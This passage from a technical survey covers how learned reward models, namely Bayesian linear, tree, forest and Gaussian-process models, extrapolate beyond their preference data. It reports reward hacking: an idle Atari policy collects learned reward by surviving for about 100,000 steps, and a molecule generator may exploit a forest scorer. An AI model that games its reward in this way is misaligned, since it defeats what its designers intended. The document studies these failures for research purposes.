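In Lavaland, the grid world described earlier, the designer's map had no lava, and the robot later drove through lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues respond by treating the reward the designer wrote as evidence about the true one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior on the map they had in mind.

Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, and let φ̃ be the average feature totals of a robot that optimizes them on the training map. If the true weights are w, the probability that the designer writes w̃ is proportional to exp(β w · φ̃), where a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives

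P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. With no lava on the training map, the lava total is zero for each of those rewards. The lava weight therefore multiplies zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), and its posterior equals its prior. Evidence about dirt, grass and targets still narrows the other weights.

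Computing each term of Z(w) requires solving a planning problem, so the paper approximates Z(w). One approximation samples a limited set of possible rewards. The other sums over trajectories, as if the designer had given β demonstrations of good behavior on the training map.

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In two simple versions, the robot read terrain indicators directly, and in one of these the two sensors' readings no longer matched at test time. In two harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator, and each terrain produced 50 noisy numbers. The intended rewards were 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The designer either fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers from 1,000 sample cells or first trained a classifier to sort cells into the three known terrains.

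A robot using Inverse Reward Design with cautious planning entered lava in a smaller share of runs than one that took the written reward literally. The method worked about as well on the raw numbers as on the indicators, because rewards that penalize lava's unfamiliar readings were as likely as the written one. Both robots entered lava more often with the classifier, which puts every lava cell into a familiar category and is likely to label at least one a target.

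### Worst-case planning needs a reference point

Maximizing expected reward over the posterior does not make the robot more cautious, because with a linear reward it is the same as using the average weights. If the average lava weight were zero, the robot would again receive no penalty for crossing lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weight vectors from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across the set.

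They take the worst case either over the whole trajectory or separately at each time step. The separate version was substantially more robust because one sample can penalize lava heavily while another does the same for a different terrain. The whole-trajectory version needs a single sample that heavily penalizes every risky terrain.

Adding a constant to one sampled reward function can change which route a worst-case planner chooses, but not which route has the highest expected reward. Suppose one function scores route A at 5 and route B at 3, and another scores A at 1 and B at 2. The worst cases are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the robot takes B. If we subtract 3 from both of the first function's scores, A still scores 2 points higher than B under that function, but the worst cases become 1 for A and 0 for B, so the robot takes A.

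Rewards have no natural zero, so the robot must measure each route against a reference that scores zero under every sample. The choice of reference can decide which route the robot takes. It takes A if A is the reference, because B is 2 points worse in its worst case, but it takes B if B is the reference, because A is then 1 point worse in its worst case.

The paper compares three references:

- **The starting state** makes the robot stay where it is when the rewards are very uncertain.
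- **The average features from training** make it fall back on behavior that resembles training.
- **A total over all possible trajectories** rewards a route for doing well relative to the alternatives under each sample.

The training features worked best, which the authors attribute to the similarity of the training and test maps. A robot would lose that advantage in an environment where its training behavior is impossible.

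The authors also note that a robot planning this way would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, and they propose asking the designer further questions. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tried this with simulated answers on 12-by-12 grids, adding new features with each batch of maps. The robot reached optimal performance after about 40 belief updates, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start. Until then, its caution hurt its performance. In one example it stayed close to its starting point, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success".

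### Linear rewards on learned features

A linear model can use features from a neural network instead of hand-written ones. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which puts a Bayesian linear reward on top of a neural network. Researchers have since added similar layers to language models.

The network turns four consecutive frames of an Atari game into 64 numbers. Brown and colleagues train it to rank recorded games and to perform several prediction tasks, such as working out which action came between two frames or how much time separates them. They then freeze the network and infer only the 64 weights of the last layer.

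The data were 12 recordings of mediocre play, which yield 66 ranked pairs. The feature totals of each recording never change, so testing a new weight vector takes only a few multiplications. A laptop drew 100,000 posterior samples in about five minutes, while an older Bayesian method needed more than 10 hours of reinforcement learning for a single sample. Every weight vector has length 1, which keeps the weights from growing without bound when the preferences are separable.

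The learned rewards extrapolated well in some cases. Agents trained on them scored higher on average than the best recording in all five games tested. In Breakout, they averaged about 390 points, compared with 32 for the best recording.

The posterior also gives a lower bound on how well any policy performs. A policy's expected return is w times its average feature totals, so each sampled w gives one estimate, and the fifth percentile of these estimates is a 95% lower bound. Brown and colleagues tested whether this bound could be used to detect a policy that exploits the learned reward by pressing no buttons. In some games, such a policy survives until the emulator stops it after about 100,000 steps, and it collects a little learned reward at each step.

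| Game | Policy | Mean predicted return | 95% lower bound | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | Partly trained on the true score | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider | No buttons | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Partly trained on the true score | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Breakout | No buttons | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
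| Seaquest | Partly trained on the true score | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 |
| Seaquest | No buttons | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy ranks well by the mean but, correctly, poorly by the lower bound. In Breakout, the bound places the idle policy below the partly trained one, but it gives the best player by far the lowest value. Brown and colleagues suggest this happened because no recording reached the top layers of bricks. The bound penalizes unfamiliar success, just as Lavaland's robot would avoid the pot of gold.

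In Seaquest the test fails completely. The mean predicted reward per step is about 0.025 for both policies, so the idle policy's higher return comes almost entirely from its length, which is 44 times greater. Even at the fifth percentile, the predicted reward for each idle step is slightly above zero, and because the model extrapolates linearly in the feature totals, these small rewards add up to a large return over 100,000 steps.

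New labels corrected both failures. In Seaquest, adding one ranked recording of idle play lowered the idle policy's bound from 842.5 to −578.2. In Breakout, adding two recordings, one of the best player ranked above the original 12 and one of idle play ranked below them, raised the best player's bound from −370.2 to 289.1. But someone had to suspect those policies before adding the labels, and the Seaquest bound gave no reason to suspect the idle policy.

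### Missing features

We have assumed so far that the feature map responds in some way to whatever matters. If two states have identical features, every weight vector gives them the same reward, so the posterior has no uncertainty about the difference in their rewards. For example, if a robot's only features are speed and fullness, its reward model gives a trip past a toddler the same reward as a trip through an empty room at the same speed and fullness.

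More labels can make the problem worse, because the posterior narrows around the best-fitting weights even when no weights give the true reward. In the earlier example, the true reward of an explanation with x worked examples was 1.25x − 0.25x², and the linear model lacked the feature x². With a weak prior and 1,000 comparisons of each pair among x = 0, 1 and 2, a Bayesian linear model would predict a reward of about 7.5 at x = 10, with a standard deviation of 0.3, taking the reward at x = 0 as zero. The true value is −12.5, more than 60 standard deviations lower.

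Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn that if Lavaland's terrain were given as red, green and blue color values, probably no linear function of the three would match the true reward, and their method could not be expected to work well. Brown and colleagues say that their bounds are safe only if the pretrained features are good, and they leave detecting missing features to future work.

Some robots can detect a missing feature from a person's corrections. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the robot estimates how well its features can explain a physical correction and learns less from corrections that they explain poorly. This reduced unintended learning in a user study, but the method doesn't identify the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the person teaches the missing feature directly by guiding the robot from states where the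 feature is strong to states where it is absent. The robot learns the feature from these movements and adds it to the reward. This took less data and generalized better than learning an entire reward from raw states. Both methods start from a correction, so they can't help until a person has seen the robot mishandle the missing feature.

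## Tree reward models

A reward tree assigns each state a reward using yes-or-no tests that each compare one feature with a threshold, such as "is the speed at least 0.7 meters per second?" Each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds a reward. Each test cuts the feature space at a right angle to one axis, so every leaf corresponds to a rectangular box, and all states in that box get the same reward. Researchers use trees mainly because people can read them. A tree with 20 leaves fits on a page, and an engineer can trace any reward to a few tests.

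### Constant beyond the last threshold

A tree gives a reward to any state, however unusual. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) defines the reward of any feature vector as the value of the leaf it falls into.

If the highest speed threshold in the kitchen robot's tree is 0.7 meters per second, two trips that differ only in speed, one at 1 meter per second and one at 11, pass and fail the same tests and reach the same leaf. Likewise, varying any other feature above its highest threshold or below its lowest doesn't change the leaf. The outermost boxes therefore extend indefinitely, and as a state moves away from the data in any direction, its predicted reward stays constant once it crosses the last threshold.

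Fitting algorithms place a tree's thresholds at values in the data or midway between them, so none fall outside the labeled range. A tree can't split on a feature that never varied in the data. If every cup in the data was equally full, the tree gives a full cup the same reward as an empty one, as would a linear model with a ridge penalty.

### What flat scores do to an optimizer

A tree's score for a single state never exceeds its highest leaf reward. Once a state falls in the leaf with the highest reward, an optimizer can't raise the score by pushing the state's features further. A linear reward, by contrast, can keep rising as the robot speeds up.

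The total reward over a trajectory can still grow without limit. If every leaf reward is positive, an agent that can prolong an episode collects more with each extra step, as the idle policy did in Seaquest. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) guard against this in a simulated landing task by shifting all rewards to zero or below, because episodes that end early in that task have usually succeeded.

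Flat boxes also make search harder. The reward is constant inside a box and jumps at the walls, so its gradient gives a search method no direction to follow. Sampling still works, and the planner in the aircraft experiments relies on it. The planner draws 20 action sequences, shifts its search toward the best five and repeats this ten times. It makes progress only if some sequences reach a better box.

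Every state in a box gets the same score, so the optimizer has no basis for preferring a labeled state to an absurd one. In the earlier example, the tree gave explanations with 2, 3 and 10 worked examples the same reward. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) includes a small case in which three comparisons among three points produce a tree that ranks a whole plane. The method generates its next query by choosing which leaves to compare and then drawing points from them at random.

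When states tie, the optimizer's choice depends on how often it proposes each one. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(r/τ) and rescales, so two responses with equal rewards keep their original odds. If the reference policy produces one absurd response for every 1,000 sensible ones in a box, the optimized policy does too. A search that samples speeds evenly from 0 to 11 meters per second has no reference policy to keep it near familiar speeds. If the best box covers every speed above 0.7, about 97% of the samples in it exceed 1 meter per second, the fastest speed the judges saw.

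A tree does better if judges prefer moderate speeds. The highest-reward leaf then has both a minimum and a maximum speed, so the optimizer stays within the labeled speeds. It may still select a full cup, because the leaf has no limit on fullness.

### Growing a tree from comparisons

Gradient descent can't place the thresholds because a small change in a threshold usually moves no labeled state into another box. Bewley and colleagues instead fit the tree in four stages.

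They first estimate each trajectory's return, g, with the Bradley–Terry formula, treating the whole trajectory as a single item. The simulated judge in their main experiments never errs, so no finite set of returns gives the best fit, as with the unanimous judges described earlier. They stop fitting when the loss levels off and rescale the estimates to a fixed spread.

The second stage turns returns into leaf rewards. If trajectory i has Tᵢ steps, of which nᵢₗ fall in leaf l, the reward of that leaf is

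rₗ = Σᵢ (gᵢ/Tᵢ) nᵢₗ / Σᵢ nᵢₗ.

A box's reward is the average of the trajectories' returns per step, weighted by the number of steps each one spends in the box. If a box contains four steps from a trajectory that averages 2 per step, two from one that averages 1, and three from one that averages 0, its reward is (4 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0)/9, or about 1.1.

The third stage grows the tree from a single box. In every box, the algorithm tries splitting on each feature at every midpoint between neighboring values in the data. It repeatedly adds the split that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree predicts wrongly, stopping when no split helps or the tree has 100 leaves. It then removes splits one at a time, least important first, until only one box remains. It keeps whichever tree, before or during pruning, has the lowest sum of wrong predictions and a small penalty per leaf.

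The formula for leaf rewards gives every step of a trajectory equal credit, although some steps surely matter more than others. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, tried using least squares to find the leaf rewards that best explained the returns while developing an earlier version of the method. This gave extreme rewards to boxes that only very good or very bad trajectories entered, even if they stayed for a single step. The weighted average can't do this, because it never exceeds the return per step of the best trajectory.

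*DT-PBO* (2025) also learns a tree directly from comparisons. It adds a probabilistic estimate of the rewards and uses this estimate to choose which comparisons to request.

### The aircraft experiments

Bewley and colleagues tested reward trees on three flight simulator tasks. In Follow, the agent turns to join another jet flying in a straight line. In Chase, it pursues a jet that turns at random, and in Land, it approaches a runway. They used a known reward function in place of a judge to generate 1,000 preferences over 200 trajectories, and repeated each experiment 10 times. The reward models took 30 features as input, such as distance, altitude and roll.

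The main measure is a regret ratio. It takes the true return that an agent loses by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one, and divides it by the loss of a random policy. An agent that does as well as one with the true reward scores 0, and a random policy scores 1. These are the medians:

| Task | Neural network | Tree split on wrong predictions | Tree split on variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
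| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

Networks did best on every task. The last column uses the earlier method's splitting rule, which minimizes the variance of the return estimates within each box. The negative figure means agents did slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one, perhaps because the learned reward guided the planner more smoothly.

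Trees fell furthest behind networks on Follow, because its true reward is linear and a tree has to approximate a slope with steps. The gap was smaller on the other two tasks, whose true rewards contain thresholds. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees catch up as the true reward becomes less linear, but say that three tasks are too few to settle it. On Follow and Land, the better trees predicted the direction of preferences more accurately than the networks, but their agents performed worse. This is further evidence that a reward model's accuracy on comparisons is a poor guide to the behavior it produces.

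The best tree for Chase had 17 leaves and a regret ratio of −0.011. It had correctly learned that the agent should stay above an altitude of 50, and only 8 of 500 test flights dropped below that altitude. It had not learned the ideal distance of 20 to the other jet. Its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so it gives the ideal distance and a collision the same reward if no other tested feature differs.

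Most of this tree's boxes extend far beyond the data. A tree with 17 leaves has 16 tests, and bounding a box on both sides in one feature takes two of them. Each box is therefore bounded on both sides in at most 8 of the 30 features. In the remaining features, at least 22, it is open on one or both sides, except where a feature has physical limits.

An open box can give bad states a high reward, as leaf 13 of the same tree does. It covers states more than 73 units from the other jet that also meet the other conditions on its branch. Only one timestep in the dataset fell into it, from the eighth-best of the 200 trajectories, so the averaging formula sets the leaf's reward to that trajectory's return per step. Every state in the box therefore gets the reward of an excellent flight, however far it is from the other jet. Under the true reward, a distance of 1,000 is 926 points worse than a distance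 of 74, but the tree scores them equally if both states fall in leaf 13.

The flaw did no visible harm, since this was the best of the ten trees for Chase. Bewley and colleagues found it by plotting the tree's predictions against the true reward, which isn't available when the preferences come from people. But the tree let them trace the error to a single timestep, which would be much harder with a neural network.

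An uncertainty measure might not have exposed leaf 13. Bewley and Lecue attach a variance to each leaf, based on how much return per step differs among the trajectories that visit it. If only one trajectory visits a leaf, the variance is zero. The variance is also constant within each box, so it does not grow with distance from the data.

The regret ratios don't measure how well trees score states outside the support, because they combine any errors there with errors inside the support and with imperfect planning. The simulated judge also compared each new trajectory with earlier ones, and the researchers then regrew the tree from scratch, so the labels covered the states the agent visited.

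### Boxes that were too large

Bewley and Lecue's earlier experiments include clearer failures. They used about 600 labels per task, from a simulated judge or from people, and tested the method on a fixed set of recordings and during training.

The fixed recordings came from an earlier agent while it was training on the true reward, and 62 people supplied the comparisons. In a maze with food at the top, most trajectories that reached the upper third went on to the food. The tree gave a high reward to the entire upper third, so the new agent had no incentive to continue to the food. In a driving task, the car always started facing right, and most successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead to a goal on that side. The tree penalized leaving a narrow corridor around the starting line, and one agent drove straight ahead even when the goal was behind it. Both are cases of causal confusion,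 in which a model rewards something that merely accompanies success, and neural reward models have the same problem.

When one person gave feedback during training, the main problem was freezing the reward too early. In a lunar landing task, the researchers froze the tree after 100 trajectories. The frozen tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any vertical speed, so the agent descended fast and crashed. The learned reward stayed high while the true reward gradually fell.

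They then spread the same number of labels over more of the training. The first tree did not distinguish slow arrivals from fast ones, but labels from later in training allowed the new tree to do so. It rewarded slow descent and penalized falling faster than 0.55, and the agent landed softly.

### Differentiable trees

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replace hard tests with soft ones so that gradient descent can train the whole tree. In the simplest version, a test sends a state x to the left with probability

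p(x) = σ(β(w · x + b)),

where w and b are learned and a larger β makes the test sharper. The tree's reward is the average of its leaf rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. The engineer sets the lowest and highest possible rewards in advance, so the score is still bounded.

Soft tests change how a tree extrapolates. For example, a tree with one soft test and two leaves might give a trip at speed v a reward of σ(2(v − 0.7)). The reward is 0.65 at 1 meter per second, 0.99 at 3 and just under 1 at 11. It levels off, as in an ordinary tree, but never stops rising, so an optimizer that only compares scores will still choose the fastest trip.

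A soft test can also depend on a feature that never varied in the data. If fullness was always zero, the weight on fullness may keep its random starting value, as in a linear model. Filling the cup can then shift a state toward a different leaf, which can't happen with hard tests.

After training, an engineer can keep the weighted average of the leaves or use only the most probable leaf. Using only one leaf makes the reward constant within each box again and easy to trace, but it can hurt performance. Kalra and Brown tested both options on two Atari games and averaged the middle half of the results. The best tree with the weighted average scored 29.3 in Breakout and 94.9 in Beam Rider, compared with 16.6 and 64.1 for the best results with single leaves. A neural reward model scored 48.9 and 254.9. Kalra and Brown suspect that rewards from single leaves are too sparse for the agent to learn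 from.

Their CartPole experiment comes closer to a test outside the support of the training data. An agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and the true reward requires both an upright pole and a cart near the middle of the track. That data came from random play, in which the pole usually fell long before the cart strayed. The learned tree relied almost entirely on the pole's angle.

From the usual starting position, agents trained on the single-leaf rewards got the maximum true score of 200, and those trained on a neural reward model averaged 156. When the cart started at the edge of the permitted track, the averages fell to 7.7 for the tree and 20.7 for the network. Agents trained on the true reward still averaged 172 from there, so the task was still feasible. The tree extrapolated no better than the network, but anyone who read its three tests before training an agent could see that cart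 position was missing.

### Forests and boosted trees

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. Each tree's prediction is constant beyond its last threshold, so the average is constant beyond all of these thresholds and can't exceed the highest leaf value in the forest. The trees' disagreement is also constant there.

Boosting adds trees together, fitting each new tree to the errors of the previous ones. The sum is also constant far from the data, but it can exceed the score of every labeled state. Suppose one tree adds a point for fast trips and another adds a point for smooth ones. If every labeled trip was either fast and jerky or slow and smooth, each scores 1, while a fast, smooth trip scores 2. The higher score may well be right, but no label supports it. Optimization will tend toward such combinations, and a model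 with hundreds of trees has many of them.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) used boosted trees as reward models for language models. The trees take a numerical summary of one response and predict whether it won its comparison, without using the other response. They compared this method with neural networks trained either the same way or on the Bradley–Terry loss, using each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses. A separate "golden" reward model supplied the labels and scored the chosen responses.

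The models that predicted wins, both trees and networks, generally did better than the Bradley–Terry networks, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The labeled responses and the 500 candidates came from the same language models, so most candidates probably resembled the training data. The experiment therefore shows that boosted trees can work as reward models under strong best-of-n selection, but it provides little evidence about how they handle unfamiliar responses.

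### Forest scorers in molecule design

The most direct evidence on optimizing against forests comes from chemistry, where a generator searches for molecules that score highly under a forest fitted to limited data. The labels record whether molecules were active in laboratory tests rather than preferences, but the setup is otherwise similar. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Optimization of Albumin Binders* uses reinforcement learning to maximize a forest's predicted probability that a molecule binds to a blood protein. *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* uses forests because they are less sensitive to small changes in the input than deep networks or linear models. A small change often leaves a state in the same boxes, but this offers no protection against large changes.

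Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reexamined an experiment by Renz and colleagues in which a generator maximized the share of trees in one forest that classified a molecule as active. Two control forests scored the same molecules. One was trained on the same data with a different random seed, and the other on the other half of the dataset. As the first forest's score rose, the control scores lagged well behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generator was exploiting quirks of the first forest.

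Langevin and colleagues found much of the same gap without any optimization. They held out a tenth of the molecules and scored them with all three forests. For the held-out molecules that the first forest scored highest, its scores differed by about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, from those of the forest trained on the other half of the data. During optimization, the control scores stayed within the range that this initial disagreement predicted. The datasets had only 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active.

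The researchers then made the forests agree better before optimizing. For one dataset, they doubled the number of trees to 200 and required at least three molecules in each leaf instead of one. A similar minimum would have ruled out leaf 13, which held a single timestep. For another, they split the molecules into two closely matched halves. In both cases, the gap during optimization nearly disappeared.

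This weakens the case that the generator was exploiting the forest, but Langevin and colleagues say it doesn't rule out exploitation. The controls were other forests, and nobody made the molecules to measure their true activity. Forests trained on similar data can place a strange molecule in similar boxes, so their agreement is weak evidence that its score is right. Even when the forests agreed, some generated molecules were chemically implausible, with long chains of sulfur atoms or the same ring repeated many times. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a review, also lists reward hacking among the risks of searching for molecules with high scores.

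## Gaussian-process reward models

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. A Gaussian-process reward model starts with a distribution over every state's reward, and each comparison between two states changes that distribution most for states near them. With the usual settings, uncertainty grows with distance from the compared states, which doesn't happen in a tree or a forest.

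Under a Gaussian process, the rewards of any finite set of states have a joint normal distribution. Two functions define it. The prior mean gives each state's expected reward before anyone labels anything, and is usually zero everywhere. The kernel k(s, s′) gives the covariance between the rewards of two states. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, which many papers call the Gaussian or RBF kernel:

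k(s, s′) = v₀ exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)).

Here d is the distance between the two states' features, v₀ is the prior variance of each reward, and ℓ is the length scale. The correlation between the two states' rewards falls to 0.14 at d = 2ℓ and 0.01 at d = 3ℓ.

### Fitting a Gaussian process to comparisons

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, placed this prior on a hidden reward function and inferred the function from pairwise choices alone. They assumed that a judge perceives each reward with an independent normal error of standard deviation σ and picks whichever seems higher. This gives

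P(A over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With σ = 1, a difference of 1 gives 76%, compared with 73% under the Bradley–Terry formula.

Multiplying the normal prior by these probabilities gives a posterior that is no longer normal. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak:

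1. **Find the peak.** The fitted rewards r̂ of the labeled states minimize −Σ ln Φ(z) + ½ rᵀK⁻¹r, where z is the argument of Φ for each comparison and K holds the covariances between labeled states. The first term measures how badly the rewards explain the choices. The second penalizes rewards that are unlikely under the prior, such as very different rewards for two similar states. The problem is convex, so a local minimum is also the global one.
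2. **Measure the curvature.** The matrix W holds the second derivatives of the first term at the peak. It shows how tightly the comparisons constrain the rewards.
3. **Predict.** For a new state s, let kₛ be the list of its covariances with the labeled states. The mean and variance of its reward are

μ(s) = kₛᵀ K⁻¹ r̂,

v(s) = k(s, s) − kₛᵀ (I + WK)⁻¹ W kₛ.

The mean is a weighted sum of kernels, Σ βᵢ k(s, sᵢ), with one weight for each labeled state. Every comparison raises the winner's weight and lowers the loser's by the same amount, so the weights add to zero. In the variance, k(s, s) is the prior variance, and the second term is the amount by which the labels reduce it.

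The computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct labeled states, however many comparisons there are among them.

### Return to the prior

A stationary kernel depends only on the displacement between two states. The squared-exponential kernel is stationary and also shrinks to zero with distance. Far from every labeled state, all the entries of kₛ therefore approach zero, and the two formulas become

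μ(s) → 0, the prior mean, and v(s) → v₀, the prior variance.

The length scale determines how far a state must be from the data for this to happen. Suppose judges have compared the kitchen robot's trips only at 0.5 and 1 meter per second, and so many times that the faster trip's advantage is certain to be 1 point. With a prior variance of 1, the Gaussian process predicts the following advantages over the trip at 1 meter per second (± marks one standard deviation):

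| Length scale (m/s) | Trip at 1.5 m/s | Trip at 3 m/s | Trip at 11 m/s | Highest-scoring speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −0.48 ± 1.22 | −0.50 ± 1.23 | −0.50 ± 1.23 | 1.02 m/s |
| 0.5 | +0.10 ± 0.88 | −0.50 ± 1.34 | −0.50 ± 1.34 | 1.27 m/s |
| 2 | +0.91 ± 0.10 | +1.92 ± 0.75 | −0.50 ± 1.41 | 2.76 m/s |

With the longest length scale, the prediction at 1.5 meters per second is close to the straight-line value (+1), with little uncertainty. At 11 meters per second, all three models have returned to the prior. An optimizer that maximizes the mean still leaves the labeled range in every row, but the length scale limits how far it goes.

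Chu and Ghahramani choose the length scale by maximizing the evidence, which is the probability of the observed choices averaged over all the reward functions in the prior. They can also give each feature its own length scale to learn from the data which features matter. Separate length scales had mixed effects on five benchmark datasets. They lowered the error rate on house prices from 12.9% to 10.4%, but raised it from 14.4% to 16.6% on a dataset with 27 features and only 100 training pairs.

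The evidence can't determine the length scale of a feature that never varied in the data. If every cup was empty, the length scale for fullness doesn't affect the covariances between labeled trips. The evidence is therefore the same for every value, and a gradient-based search leaves the length scale at its starting value. With Chu and Ghahramani's usual starting values and two features, filling the cup multiplies a trip's covariance with every labeled trip by exp(−¼), or about 0.78. This default setting alone would lower a trip's score from 0.5 with an empty cup to 0.39 with a full one.

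### Anchoring the zero

In the table, a very distant trip scores 0.5 points below the faster labeled trip and 0.5 points above the slower one. Its score is exactly halfway between theirs because the two labeled trips have equal and opposite weights. With more labeled states, a distant state usually scores above those that lose their comparisons and below those that win.

With preference data, lowering the prior mean from 0 to −10 doesn't make unfamiliar states rank lower, because the rewards of labeled and unlabeled states all fall by 10.

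Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, fix the zero by choosing an arbitrary point c and setting its reward to zero. With a prior variance of 1, their kernel is

k_c(s, s′) = k(s, s′) − k(s, c) k(s′, c),

which is the covariance that remains after observing r(c) = 0. The variance is zero at c and rises to its prior value far away.

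They argue that this adds no assumption, because shifting any reward function to make it zero at c leaves its preferences unchanged. That is true of each function, but the choice of c still affects the predictions. The mean returns to zero far from the data, and zero is now the reward of c, so the model predicts that a distant state is as good as c. In the example, a trip at 11 meters per second ties with the faster trip if c is the faster trip, but scores one point below it if c is the slower trip. The better c is, the better unknown states look on average.

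An engineer can avoid this by measuring rewards relative to c without treating r(c) = 0 as an observation. The kernel then becomes k(s, s′) − k(s, c) − k(s′, c) + k(c, c), and the predicted reward differences are the same for every c.

The relevant uncertainty is also in the difference between two rewards. With a length scale of 0.5, the rewards of the two labeled trips each have a standard deviation of 0.90, even though the difference between them is certain. The variance of a difference is v(s) + v(s′) − 2 cov(s, s′), and the covariance term removes the uncertainty that the two states share.

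### Choosing questions by information gain

Bıyık and colleagues wanted to learn a reward from a handful of questions, so they select each question by how much its answer should reveal about the reward function. The expected information gain of a pair is

H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)],

where H is entropy in bits. The first term measures how uncertain the answer is, given the comparisons so far. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the reward function were known, averaged over the posterior.

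Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance for each answer in two different pairs. In one pair, the trajectories are equally good under every reward function, so the person's answer would be a coin flip and the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. In the other, one trajectory is much better but the model can't predict which. The answer would be nearly certain if the reward function were known, so the gain is close to 1 bit. The rule therefore favors questions that a person can answer reliably but whose answers the model can't predict. Comparing a trajectory with itself never gains information under this rule, whereas an earlier method for linear rewards sometimes favored such comparisons.

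When two states have equal mean rewards, the gain rises with the variance of the difference between their rewards. That variance is largest when the states are far apart and at least one is far from the data, so the rule often selects questions about unlabeled regions.

### Driving, throwing and mini-golf

Bıyık and colleagues first tested their method in two simulations. In Driver, another car cuts in front of the robot's car, and the reward features are the distance to that car, speed, heading and distance from the lane center. In Tosser, a robot hits a falling capsule toward baskets, and the features are how far the capsule travels and how many times it flips. A simulated judge answered up to 200 questions with some random error. Its true reward was either linear or quadratic in the features, with random coefficients. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

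When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process learned it better than a linear model, whose accuracy varied widely from run to run. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. In both simulations, choosing questions by information gain worked better than choosing them at random.

Random actions produce mostly dull trajectories, such as a car that barely moves, so the researchers selected test trajectories spread across the feature space. This gives rare behavior more weight than an ordinary held-out set would. They note that with a larger test set, dull trajectories would dominate again, and random questions could appear to work as well as deliberately chosen ones.

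In the user study, 10 people taught a real robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot didn't know where the targets were and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were also the reward model's two features. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random test questions. The robot then played the shot that each learned reward ranked highest, and the person rated it from 1 to 9 (± marks one standard error):

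| Reward model | Choice of questions | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of final shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process | Information gain | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear | Information gain | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The first method beat each of the others by a statistically significant margin on both measures, although the accuracy figures come from only 50 test answers per method.

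The linear model was as accurate as the Gaussian process with random questions, but its final shots got much lower ratings. Because a linear reward is highest on the boundary, the model's best shot always lay near a corner of the region the robot could reach. It did well only when someone's favorite target happened to be near the edge. A linear model could have represented these preferences if its features had been the distances to the eight targets, but an engineer would have had to supply the targets' locations.

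The study is good evidence that a flexible model can find a maximum inside the feasible region, but weaker evidence about how such a model extrapolates, because the robot could ask about shots from anywhere in that region.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, added a simulated swimming robot with 10 features drawn directly from its states and actions. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process still trailed the linear model after 200 questions, which the researchers attribute to the number of features. Choosing the pair of trajectories for each question from a pool of 1,000 took more than 80 seconds on average. Requiring each pair to include the current favorite cut this to 0.12 seconds and initially found good trajectories with fewer questions in Driver and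 the swimming task. In Driver, however, the unrestricted rule did better in the end, perhaps because the restricted rule explored too few of the options that looked bad.

### How the kernel changes extrapolation

A Gaussian process doesn't have to return to its prior mean away from the data. With the linear kernel k(s, s′) = φ(s) · φ(s′)/α, it is the same model as Bayesian linear regression on r(s) = w · φ(s) with an independent normal prior of variance 1/α on each weight. The prior variance of a state's reward is |φ(s)|²/α, which grows without limit as the features grow. The mean is linear in the features, as in the linear reward models described earlier.

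Adding two kernels is equivalent to adding two independent random functions. With a linear kernel plus a squared-exponential one, the model can bend near the data but follows a straight line far from it.

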